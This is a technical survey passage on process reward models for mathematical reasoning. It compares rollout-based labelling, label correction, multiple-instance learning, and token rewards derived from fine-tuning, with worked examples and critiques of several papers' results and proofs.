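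A bigger problem is that each output has only one label, which is a noisy estimate of a prefix's chance of success. If half the continuations of a prefix succeed, its ideal score is 0.5, but every label is 0 or 1, so it is off by 0.5. Averaging many labels for the same prefix would remove this error, but most prefixes longer than a few words occur only once in the training data, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Long outputs don't help much, because the 200 training examples from a 200-token solution all share one label and their errors don't cancel out.

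### Temporally coherent reward modelling

One way to reduce the noise is to make the scores of neighbouring prefixes consistent. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) does this for ordinary reward models trained on preferences, which learn to score only the last token of a response. When responses were cut in half, the ordinary models picked the better of two 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

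Let $r_k$ be the model's score after token $k$ and $r_K$ its score for the full response. For each response, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM) adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss on the final scores:

$$0.1 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(r_{k-1} - \mathrm{sg}[r_k]\right)^2 + 0.01 \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_K]\right)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the bracketed score as a fixed target. The first penalty ties each prefix to the next one, and the second ties each prefix to the end. They correspond to the two standard ways of learning values in reinforcement learning, temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning.

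By the same argument as for squared error above, the first penalty is smallest when each score equals the average of the next score over the possible next tokens. Applying this backwards from the end gives every prefix the expected final score. Scores can still jump at an important token, as long as the possible jumps average to zero. Without the stop-gradient, the best score would lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so the scores would lag behind the text.

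Nikulkov trained models of several sizes on about 72,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model picked the better response when given the full text and when given only the first half.

| Model size | Ordinary reward model (full / half) | Implicit PRM, DPO (full / half) | TCRM (full / half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
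| 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |

TCRM kept the accuracy on full responses, where the implicit PRM lost 6 to 11 points, and at 32B it was clearly best on half responses. Its gain on half responses at that size was 29 points, less than the gain implied by the abstract's "from 50% to 88.9%". A model could also do well on half responses by recognising which writer is generally better, without knowing which words were good or bad. TCRM was only slightly better than the implicit PRM at finding the first error in mathematical solutions when both learned from the same maths data (44.9 against 43.2).

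If the scores were true expectations, the remaining change, $r_K - r_k$, would be uncorrelated with the current score, $r_k$. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so high scores tended to rise further and low scores to fall further. This means the intermediate scores are not extreme enough. They are also only as good as the final score, because that is their target. If the model overrates a response, it will overrate the response's prefixes too.

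He also used one frozen TCRM model in PPO as both the reward model and the value model, which PPO normally trains separately. This cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%, with no loss of measured quality. The reward still came from the last token, so the experiment did not test whether the token scores would make good rewards.

TCRM's smoothness penalty has the same weight at every token. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, tie the rewards of neighboring prefixes more closely when the next token was likely, because a prefix's value is the probability-weighted average of the values after each possible next token. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the next token had a probability of 0.95, it can change the value by at most 0.05. With 40,000 training samples, their method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward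 models on full responses, from 73.0% to 75.8%.

The same bound implies that advantages can miss mistakes a policy makes habitually. If a policy nearly always writes "4 × 2 = 6", the prefix value is already low before that step, so the wrong step barely changes the value.

### Labelling steps by finishing the solution many times

We can also produce more outcomes for a prefix instead of relying on similar prefixes in the data. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, it has a language model, the "completer", finish the solution $N$ times from that point, and checks the answers against the known one. The soft label is the share of correct answers. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

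Using eight rollouts per step instead of one reduces the typical error of a soft label from 0.5 to about 0.18 for a prefix with a true value of 0.5. But a ten-step solution then requires 80 rollouts. Wang and colleagues labelled about 270,000 solutions for MATH alone, which would require over 21 million rollouts at ten steps each.

They checked the labels against their own judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts per step, but became less accurate with more rollouts, because one lucky success is enough to give a step a hard label of 1. If a wrong step leaves a 5% chance of success, it gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 19% for four rollouts, 34% for eight and 96% for 64. Soft labels don't have this problem, and moved closer to the human judgements as $N$ grew.

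Even so, Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on the two kinds of label, and used hard labels for convenience. When LLaMA2-70B wrote 256 candidate solutions per problem, selecting one with the resulting PRM gave a correct answer on 44.5% of MATH-500, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. With DeepSeek-67B, the PRM beat both by less than two points.

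*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* introduces OmegaPRM, which needs fewer rollouts because it uses binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. It samples eight rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; if none does, it searches the first half. In the paper's example, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6 and none succeed after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. For a solution in 16 pieces, the search takes four rounds of eight rollouts, or 32 in total, instead of the 128 needed to test every piece.

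OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and searches them one by one for errors. It gives priority to failed rollouts that start from a point where most rollouts succeed, since these contain mistakes the policy could have avoided. The paper reports 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 from testing every step with the same computing budget. Binary search reduces the work only by a factor of four for a solution split into 16 pieces, so most of this 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts and from counting many examples that share a beginning.

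Here, PRMs trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for those trained on hard labels. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, which concerns choosing among finished solutions. OmegaPRM's advantage in that use was small. Majority voting over 64 solutions from Gemini Pro solved 67.2% of MATH-500, and weighting the votes by the PRM's scores raised this to 69.4%.

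A PRM trained to predict success may still predict it badly. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that a PRM's scores were poor estimates of the chance of success, and were worse when more steps remained. Searching step by step with these scores took much more compute than best-of-N and did not solve more problems.

### Measuring progress with a second model

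A prefix value gives a useless remark a high score if it follows a good start. Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed process advantage verifiers in 2024 to give credit for progress as well. As Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, restate it, the reward for step $y_t$ is

$$V^\pi(s_{t+1}) + \alpha\left[V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)\right].$$

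The first term is the prefix value under the policy $\pi$. The bracketed term is the step's advantage under a second model $\mu$, the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that advantage.

The prover $\mu$ should be a different model from the policy $\pi$, because if $\mu = \pi$, the reward becomes $(1+\alpha)V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - \alpha V^\pi(s_t)$. The last term is the same for every candidate next step, so the candidates rank as they would by prefix value alone, and the bonus does not help choose between them.

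The prover also shouldn't be too strong or too weak, or its success rates will barely differ between a useful step and an empty remark. A very strong prover can solve the problem from anywhere, so it might succeed 99% of the time after the useful step and 98% after the remark. A very weak one might succeed 1% of the time after the step and 0% after the remark. A prover in between might succeed 70% and 40% of the time, which separates the two clearly, even if it's weaker than the policy. Lee and colleagues therefore paired an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter prover. The extra rollouts more than doubled the number of generated tokens, but the resulting PRM was better at finding first errors than one trained on plain rollout labels.

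### When the completer repairs a step or fails after it

Because rollout labels depend on the completer, they can go wrong in both directions, as two invented cases show.

In the first case, a strong completer continues the pencil solution after the wrong step "4 packs cost 4 × 2 = 6 euros". In six of eight rollouts it writes that 4 × 2 is 8, subtracts that from 20 and gets the correct 12 euros. In the other two it uses 6 and gets 14.

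The second problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. A solution begins with the correct step "333 are divisible by 3 and 200 by 5". In all eight rollouts, a weak completer adds these to get 533, which counts the 66 multiples of 15 twice. The correct answer is 467.

| Step | Valid? | Correct rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 packs cost 6 euros | no | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
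| 333 are divisible by 3 and 200 by 5 | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second label might be due to chance. If the weak completer succeeds 10% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, and more rollouts would correct the hard label. But its soft label would settle at 0.1, while the soft label of the wrong pencil step would stay near 0.75. Both would be accurate estimates of the prefix value but misleading about whether the step is valid. When researchers call rollout labels noisy, they often mean this mismatch between value and validity, which no number of rollouts removes. It also causes errors in OmegaPRM's binary search, because a single rollout that repairs the mistake makes the search count every step up to that point as correct and look for the error later in the solution.

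*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives an example of each error in the scores of a PRM trained on rollout labels. In a solution to a problem asking for the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, the PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. In another solution, it gave only 40.3 to a step that converts 212 from base 3 and gets the right value, 23. As printed, though, an intermediate expression in that step has a 1 where a 2 belongs, so the low score may be partly deserved.

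### Correcting the labels

The same paper proposes a remedy in two stages. First, a language model judge checks each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If there is one, the rollout counts as a failure for the labelled step. In the pencil example, all six successes would become failures and both labels would drop to 0, the correct value for an invalid step. The corrected label therefore no longer estimates the chance of success.

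The second stage is for valid steps whose labels are too low. A judge that looks for errors can't correct these labels, because the steps contain no errors and a later failure doesn't make an earlier step wrong. The stage trains a PRM on the corrected labels, uses it to score every training step, and replaces a label with the score when the two differ by more than a threshold. It then retrains on the new labels, running three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first PRM gave the divisibility step 0.8, its label would rise from 0 to 0.8.

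This second stage assumes that when the PRM and a label disagree strongly, the label is usually wrong. The paper justifies this by saying that little noise remains after the first stage, but its figures make that doubtful. With the completer used for the training data, the judge raised the labels' agreement with human step labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%.

The trained PRMs nevertheless got much better at finding first errors. Their average score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. The gains in choosing among eight answers were smaller. Across four sets of maths problems, the three PRMs reached average accuracies of 71.5%, 74.7% and 75.9%. The PRM from the second stage therefore did about the same as a majority vote over the same answers (75.8%), which requires no training. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels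 did worse than taking the policy's single most likely answer (72.7%).

### Labels without rollouts

Lee and colleagues avoid rollouts almost entirely. Their method, contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI), measures how much a step changes the probability that a language model gives to the right answer, compared with several wrong ones. For a question $q$, a step $s_i$, the right answer $A$ and wrong answers $\tilde{A}_1, \dots, \tilde{A}_M$, the reward is

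$$\log \frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}.$$

In the pencil problem with 14 euros as the only wrong answer, the model might initially give 12 and 14 a probability of 0.2 each. If the step "4 packs cost 8 euros" changes these to 0.4 and 0.1, its reward is $\log 2 + \log 2 = 1.39$. If "4 packs cost 6 euros" changes them to 0.1 and 0.4 instead, its reward is −1.39. The model has to answer straight after the step, so it can't write out a correction first. This should make the method less prone to the first kind of error above.

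Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers, which the model produces itself, and average the result over four wordings of the prompt. The wrong answers are essential. When the method used both right and wrong answers, the PRM scored a correct step above a wrong one with a frequency of 0.765, where guessing gives 0.5. With the right answer alone, the figure fell to 0.419. A plausible reason is that almost any step that looks like progress makes a numerical answer more likely, whether that answer is right or wrong.

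They also argue that CPMI approximates the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric measure of how far the step moves the model's distribution over answers. This can't be true for wrong steps, because CPMI is negative when a step moves the model towards a wrong answer, while the divergence is never negative and is large for any big shift. Their derivation assumes that the right answer is a typical sample from the model after the step, which it isn't after a wrong step. This is a flaw in the justification rather than the method, since wrong steps should get a negative reward.

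CPMI took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than running eight rollouts per step. PRMs trained on its labels scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for rollout labels and 36.6 for process advantage labels. CPMI is least reliable on the first steps, when the model is still far from an answer. Using rollouts for the first step and CPMI for the rest raised the score to 36.8 and took 70% less time than using rollouts for every step. Lee and colleagues tested these PRMs only on scoring steps and choosing among finished solutions, and left reinforcement learning to future work.

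## The view that a step reward should mean the step is correct

Training on summed log-ratios lowers the reward of every line in the wrong pencil solution, including the correct first line. A rollout label measures how well some model continues from a line. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that neither method bases a step's credit on whether the step itself is correct.

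Proponents of this view slightly overstate the problem with sums, because "12 pencils make 4 packs" also appears in solutions that succeed, where training raises its reward. But the net effect of training still reflects prefix value rather than validity, so a weaker form of the objection holds.

Jia and colleagues instead assume that a solution fails if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. If this is true, a right final answer shows that every step was valid, and a wrong one shows that there is an error somewhere, which the model then has to locate.

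### A solution as a bag of prefixes

Multiple-instance learning is the standard problem of learning to locate something when only the whole is labelled. For example, a pathologist might mark a microscope slide as cancerous without outlining the tumour, and a model must learn from many such slides which regions are cancerous. Each slide is called a "bag" and its regions are called "instances". A bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive.

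Jia and colleagues treat the whole solution as the bag and each prefix as an instance. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, so every prefix after the first error is positive too. The three prefixes of the wrong pencil solution have labels 0, 1 and 1, but the training data contain only the bag's label, 1. For each prefix, the model predicts a probability of error $p_t$, so a high score is now bad. A pooling function combines these probabilities into one prediction for the solution, and the cross-entropy loss compares it with the final-answer label. After training, the first prefix with a high error probability marks the first wrong step.

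The most obvious pooling function is the maximum, since the bag's label is the maximum of the prefix labels. Jia and colleagues tried this on the Math-Shepherd solutions without using the step labels. First-error detection improved for a while and then collapsed. The PRM had turned into an ORM, with the predicted error probability in failed solutions staying near zero until it jumped at the last step.

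This happened because the last prefix is the whole solution and so determines the label by itself, whereas no region of a slide contains all the others. Suppose a four-step solution goes wrong at step 3. The correct predictions are (0, 0, 1, 1), but (0, 0, 0, 1) has the same maximum and therefore the same loss. The maximum also sends the whole training signal to the highest-scoring prefix, so the earlier ones get no correction.

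### Softmax-weighted pooling

To involve every prefix, Jia and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average in which higher error probabilities get more weight:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. The result approaches the maximum as $\tau$ approaches zero and the plain average as $\tau$ grows.

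One of their examples asks for the least possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The solution goes wrong at step 3, where it uses 2 twice. The table shows how the error probabilities from their trained PRM pool at two temperatures.

| Step | Error probability of the prefix | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Factorise 84 as 2² × 3 × 7 | 0.18 | 0.169 | 0.014 |
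| 2. Take out 7, leaving 12 = 2² × 3 | 0.03 | 0.145 | 0.006 |
| 3. Choose 7, 2, 2 and 3 | 0.84 | 0.326 | 0.370 |
| 4. Add them to get 14 | 0.94 | 0.360 | 0.610 |
| Pooled prediction | | 0.647 | 0.887 |

With this pooling, the ORM's shortcut gives a higher loss on a failed solution than the correct predictions do. At $\tau = 1$, the shortcut's predictions (0, 0, 0, 1) pool to 0.48, while the correct predictions (0, 0, 1, 1) pool to 0.73. But (1, 1, 1, 1) pools to 1 and has the lowest loss of all. Only the successful solutions, where similar opening steps appear with the label 0, keep the model from predicting that every prefix is wrong.

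The choice of temperature therefore involves a trade-off. During training, Jia and colleagues hold the weights fixed when they compute the update, so each weight is that prefix's share of the push. If the solution in the table had the label "wrong", the two correct prefixes would receive 31% of the upward push at $\tau = 1$ but only 2% at $\tau = 0.2$. Too low a temperature brings back the problem with the maximum. At $\tau = 0.05$, the last prefix would get 88% and the prefix where the error occurs only 12%. Holding the weights fixed also prevents an extra push to prefixes that already score high, which can make an early wrong guess reinforce itself.

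In their experiments, higher temperatures helped on competition problems, where solutions contain many errors, and hurt on grade-school problems. The best value varied widely, from 1.0 with final-answer labels to 0.03 on a dataset covering 14 subjects. They found the 1.0 value by trying twenty temperatures on part of ProcessBench, which has human step labels, so choosing it relied on step labels even though the training needs none.

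### What the consistency theorem assumes

Jia and colleagues prove that, at a low enough temperature, the expected loss has a single minimum, at which every prefix gets its true label. The proof assumes the weakest-link premise, a limit on the number of steps, and a constant $M$ such that no set of correct prefixes appears in failed solutions more than $M$ times as often as in successful ones.

They call this last assumption mild, but it can fail on hard problems. In the earlier example of counting the numbers divisible by 3 or 5, a weak model always failed after a correct first step. If that model writes the training solutions, the step appears only in failed solutions, and no finite $M$ is large enough. The PRM's training data therefore contain no evidence that the step is valid. Like rollout labels, this method depends on how capable a particular model is.

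The proof also requires a lower temperature than the 1.0 used in the main experiments. $\tau$ must be below 0.4 even if solutions have at most two steps, and below 0.24 if they have up to ten. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the result might hold at somewhat higher temperatures, but the proof doesn't cover the models tested in those experiments. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this tension between theory and practice, and note that the theorem doesn't show that training will reach the minimum.

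### Copying the final label, with room for doubt

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, giving every step the label of the final answer. A model trained on such labels normally learns prefix value. Under the weakest-link premise, however, the labels are wrong only for valid steps in failed solutions, and *FreePRM* treats those labels as noise.

Their model predicts three probabilities for each step: right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and a "buffer" for doubtful cases ($p^b$). The loss for a step labelled "wrong" is $-\log(p^w + \beta p^b)$, where $\beta$ is 0 or 1, and a step labelled "right" has $p^r$ in place of $p^w$. Suppose a valid step in a failed solution is labelled "wrong", and the model gives it 0.5 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.4 for the buffer. The loss is 2.30 if the buffer doesn't count ($\beta = 0$) and 0.69 if it does ($\beta = 1$), so counting the buffer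 means training pushes the model less strongly towards predicting "wrong" for the step.

If the buffer always counted, the model could put all its probability there and never judge a step. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues draw $\beta$ at random for each step, so that the buffer counts with probability $p^b$. Their proof that this rules out the collapse has the direction of the update backwards. A model that assigns probability 0.99 to the buffer and 0.005 to each verdict has an expected loss of only 0.06, whatever the step's label, and the loss approaches zero as the buffer's probability approaches 1.

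The case for the method is therefore experimental. Drawing $\beta$ at random improved first-error detection, and treating the last step differently improved it much more. Sun and colleagues remove the buffer for that step and multiply its loss by three, because its correctness is the most closely related to the final answer's. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 5 lowered the ProcessBench score by 13 points, so it needs careful tuning.

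### Right answers reached through wrong steps

The solution in the table above is a counterexample to the premise. Its answer, 14, is correct, because 3, 4 and 7 are distinct, multiply to 84 and add up to 14. But the solution got that sum from the wrong set of numbers. It would count as error-free in a training set with final-answer labels, and training would lower all four error probabilities, most strongly the two that are rightly high. FreePRM would label all four steps "right" and give the last one triple weight.

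Jia and colleagues accept that some solutions labelled "correct" contain errors, and treat this as label noise. To measure its effect, they took solutions with human step labels, replaced between 5% and 20% of the correct ones with solutions that contained errors, and kept the label "correct". First-error detection fell by only 1.5 to 2.4 points. These noise levels are realistic for easy problems, judging by the trace errors that Uesato and colleagues measured.

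The experiment probably understates the damage, though. Jia and colleagues don't report choosing replacements that reached the right answer. Errors that still lead to the right answer are likely to be of particular kinds, such as ignoring a condition that turns out not to matter. If the same kind of error is repeatedly labelled "correct" in the training data, a model can learn to accept it. Mislabelled errors are easier to recognise as noise when they are of many kinds and most of those kinds are labelled "wrong" elsewhere.

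### Solutions that correct themselves

A later step can also fix a wrong one, as when the strong completer corrected the pencil solution. The final answer there is right, so the premise implies that every step was valid, but the second step was wrong.

Jia and colleagues suggest representing the reasoning as a graph of claims, with arrows from each claim to those derived from it. When a later step withdraws a claim, that claim is removed from the graph, and the PRM scores only what remains. A drop in the error probability would then show that the step had repaired something. They don't test this idea. It also requires a way to identify which claims a step withdraws, and the training method still assumes solutions without corrections.

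Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build repair into the model. After each step, the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. For step $t$, the PRM predicts a break probability $b_t$, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\rho_t$, that it resolves an existing error. If $v_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, then

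$$v_t = v_{t-1}(1 - b_t) + (1 - v_{t-1})\,\rho_t, \qquad v_0 = 1.$$

The table applies this to the self-correcting pencil solution, with invented break and repair probabilities. The last column shows the results if repair is impossible.

| Step | Break | Repair | Valid | Valid without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pencils make 4 packs | 0.02 | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 packs cost 6 euros | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
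| Wait, 4 × 2 is 8, so they cost 8 euros | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The change is 20 − 8 = 12 euros | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

The final-answer label applies only to the last value of $v_t$. Without repair, the model predicts 0.05 for a solution labelled "correct", which gives a large loss. Training can reduce this loss mainly by lowering the break probability of the second step, even though that step is wrong. With repair, the prediction is 0.89 and the second step can keep its low score. The last score then means that the solution has no unresolved error, even though one of its steps was wrong.

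A right answer can come from reasoning that was valid throughout or from reasoning that went wrong and recovered, and an outcome label doesn't distinguish the two. Gan and colleagues therefore also train on human step labels from a fifth of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. Without the step labels, their model was almost as good at choosing among finished answers (74.2% correct compared with 74.4%) but nearly 10 points worse at finding the first error in a solution. So the main version doesn't count as a method trained without step labels, and the version trained on outcomes alone is weakest at judging validity.

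The trained model also carries little information from one step to the next. The effect of $v_{t-1}$ on $v_t$ is $1 - b_t - \rho_t$, which had a median of 0.09, so after two typical steps less than 1% of an earlier state's influence remains. Gan and colleagues describe this propagation as selective. The links between steps still matter in training. When the researchers stopped the final-answer signal from reaching earlier steps, accuracy fell by 6.7 points in beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions at every step.

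An uncorrected error remains a problem when the final answer is right, because the label is "correct" while the reasoning is invalid. Gan and colleagues reply that their outcome data was filtered, with another reward model ranking the answers and low-confidence ones dropped. This probably removes many lucky answers, but it relies on the other reward model to recognise them.

### Judging steps by a language model's own probabilities

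A method that doesn't use the final answer can't be misled by solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which takes its training signal from a language model's own probabilities. To score a step as the candidate first error, the method places a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the candidate. It then computes the score from the language model's probabilities for these signs, rescaled so that plus and minus add up to 1.

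Suppose that in the wrong pencil solution the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.95 after step 1, 0.3 after step 2 and 0.4 after step 3. The probability that step 2 is the first error is $0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$. The probability is 0.05 for step 1, 0.171 for step 3 and 0.114 for no error at all, so step 2 is the most likely first error. Its score is the logarithm of 0.665.

So far this is just a language model acting as a judge. Gadetsky and colleagues also put many marked solutions one after another in a single text, so the model's probabilities for each solution depend on the markings of the earlier ones, which serve as examples. They train a PRM by reinforcement learning to propose first-error positions that make the whole collection score high. An extra term rewards the PRM for spread-out predictions, so that it doesn't settle on particular positions too early.

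When solutions are scored together, if every solution has its first error marked at the same position, the language model picks up the pattern and the score becomes very high, wherever the real errors are. Gadetsky and colleagues correct for this. On ProcessBench, the resulting PRM scored 8 to 13 points higher at locating first errors than the same language model judging one solution at a time. Training took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on human step labels. Once trained, the PRM scores each solution separately.

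The method handles both difficult cases without special treatment. In the problem about 84, the correct answer does not affect the score, and in the self-correcting solution, step 2 is still the first error. But the PRM does not reward the repair, because Gadetsky and colleagues consider a step's correctness ambiguous once an error has occurred.

"Unsupervised" here means without new labels. The method's knowledge of mathematics comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which supplies the probabilities and is also the starting point for the PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues state that its developers didn't train it on step labels. They did train it on a great deal of human writing and then to follow instructions, and the method relies on the judgement it acquired that way. Consistency across solutions can correct errors that the model makes only occasionally. But if the model consistently accepts a certain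 kind of invalid step, a PRM that accepts it too will score well, and the method has no final answers to check against. Gadetsky and colleagues list the need for a capable language model as a limitation, and suggest using a stronger one to score the solutions while a smaller one serves as the PRM.

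## The view that imitation training already yields token rewards

Final-answer labels and preferences only help if some outputs are worse than others, and demonstrations contain only good ones. Language models usually learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to predict each next token. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Imitation* that this training, which most researchers regard as plain imitation, also teaches the model a reward for every token, which we can calculate from the model's probabilities.

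### Why good examples do not determine a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, assuming that the expert acts almost optimally. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every token earns the same reward, all choices of token are equally good, so a constant reward explains any demonstrations perfectly. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (Hao, Liu and Mou, 2022) credits Ng and Russell (2000) with showing that the problem has no unique solution.

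The usual remedy is to assume that the expert chooses partly at random but favours better tokens. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of writing token $a$ in state $s$, counting everything that follows, the expert chooses $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\beta}}.$$

A constant reward no longer fits, because an expert with nothing to gain from any token would write gibberish.

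Language models use the same formula to turn logits, their raw scores for the possible next tokens, into probabilities. These must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, which gives fine-tuning a kind of contrast between the demonstrated token and its alternatives. Suppose that after "4 packs cost 4 × 2 =" the model gives 0.60 to "8", 0.25 to "6", 0.10 to "eight" and 0.05 to everything else. If the demonstration continues with "8", training raises the logit of "8" in proportion to 0.40 and lowers those of "6" and "eight" in proportion to 0.25 and 0.10.

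So "6" acts as a negative sample, meaning that training lowers its probability even though nobody labelled it wrong. But "eight" is also a negative sample, even though it would have been just as good. The size of the reduction depends on the probability the model gave the token, not on how bad the token is. The contrast also exists only in contexts that occur in the demonstrations.

### From probabilities to token rewards

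Let $V(s) = \beta \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\beta}$. This "soft" value is the expected future reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy). The formula for the expert's choices then becomes $\beta \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Because each token leads to exactly one next state $s'$, we also have $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$. Combining the two gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

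The fine-tuned model gives the first term but not the values. As Hao and colleagues point out, adding a constant to all the logits at one state changes $V(s)$ without changing any probability. Over a complete output, all the values cancel except the one at the prompt, so the total reward is $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(s_1)$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding value differences of this kind to a reward, known as potential-based shaping, doesn't change which policy is best.

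This freedom is a serious problem for a process reward model. Suppose each line of the wrong pencil solution is one action, $\beta = 1$, and the log-probabilities are −0.2 for the correct first line and −1.5 for the wrong second line. If all the values are zero, the rewards equal these log-probabilities. If the value between the two lines is 2 and the other values stay at zero, the correct line gets a reward of −2.2 and the wrong one gets +0.5. Both reward functions explain the demonstrations equally well.

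*LC-ERD* (2026) claims that the ambiguity disappears because only one of the possible rewards has the smallest norm. But choosing that reward is only a convention, since the demonstrations are just as likely under the others.

If the expert chooses tokens by the formula above, demonstrations do determine a score for each token, namely its log-probability. This score equals $(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta$, so it is a kind of advantage, with the entropy bonus included, rather than a reward.

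### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

*Beyond Imitation* connects fine-tuning to an existing algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, which looks for the $Q$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\right] - V(s_1)$$

on average over the expert's outputs. With a value of zero at the end of the text, we can regroup this sum as $\sum_t [Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)]$. For $\beta = 1$, this is the log-probability of the output, which is exactly what fine-tuning maximises. Hao and colleagues had already proved a similar equivalence.

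The proof holds only if later tokens count as much as earlier ones and the objective contains no penalty on the reward. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes the general algorithm as fine-tuning plus a temporal-difference term, which links the values of successive states. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks that term, so it doesn't constrain the values. Under a second theorem in *Beyond Imitation*, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. But this theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, so it doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

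Li, Vu and colleagues drop the values and use the log-probabilities, from which they subtract those of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

This reward has the same form as the implicit process reward, except that neither model was trained on outcome labels. The checkpoint's log-probabilities are subtracted because a sum of log-probabilities alone favours short outputs.

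The subtraction, however, changes which outputs are best, so it is not a shaping term. An output whose probability grew from 0.001 to 0.01 in the second half of fine-tuning gets a reward of 2.30, while one that went from 0.30 to 0.60 gets 0.69. The reward therefore encourages the policy to move further in the direction fine-tuning was already taking it. This could take the policy beyond the imitator, but the theory doesn't guarantee an improvement.

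Their algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, starts from the fine-tuned model and samples outputs for the same 100,000 prompts used in fine-tuning. For each token, it adds up the rewards from that token to the end of the output, and raises or lowers the token's probability in proportion to the sum. GPT-4o then compared the resulting model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model. The table gives the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where 50% means no improvement.

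| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | 62.5 | 55.2 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| Same total reward, paid at the last token | 60.3 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 58.0 |
| Log-probabilities with value terms | 59.3 | 52.9 | 51.8 | 56.0 |
| Log-probabilities alone | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GSIL | 56.7 | 53.3 | 54.8 | 57.1 |
| SPIN | 53.3 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 54.7 |

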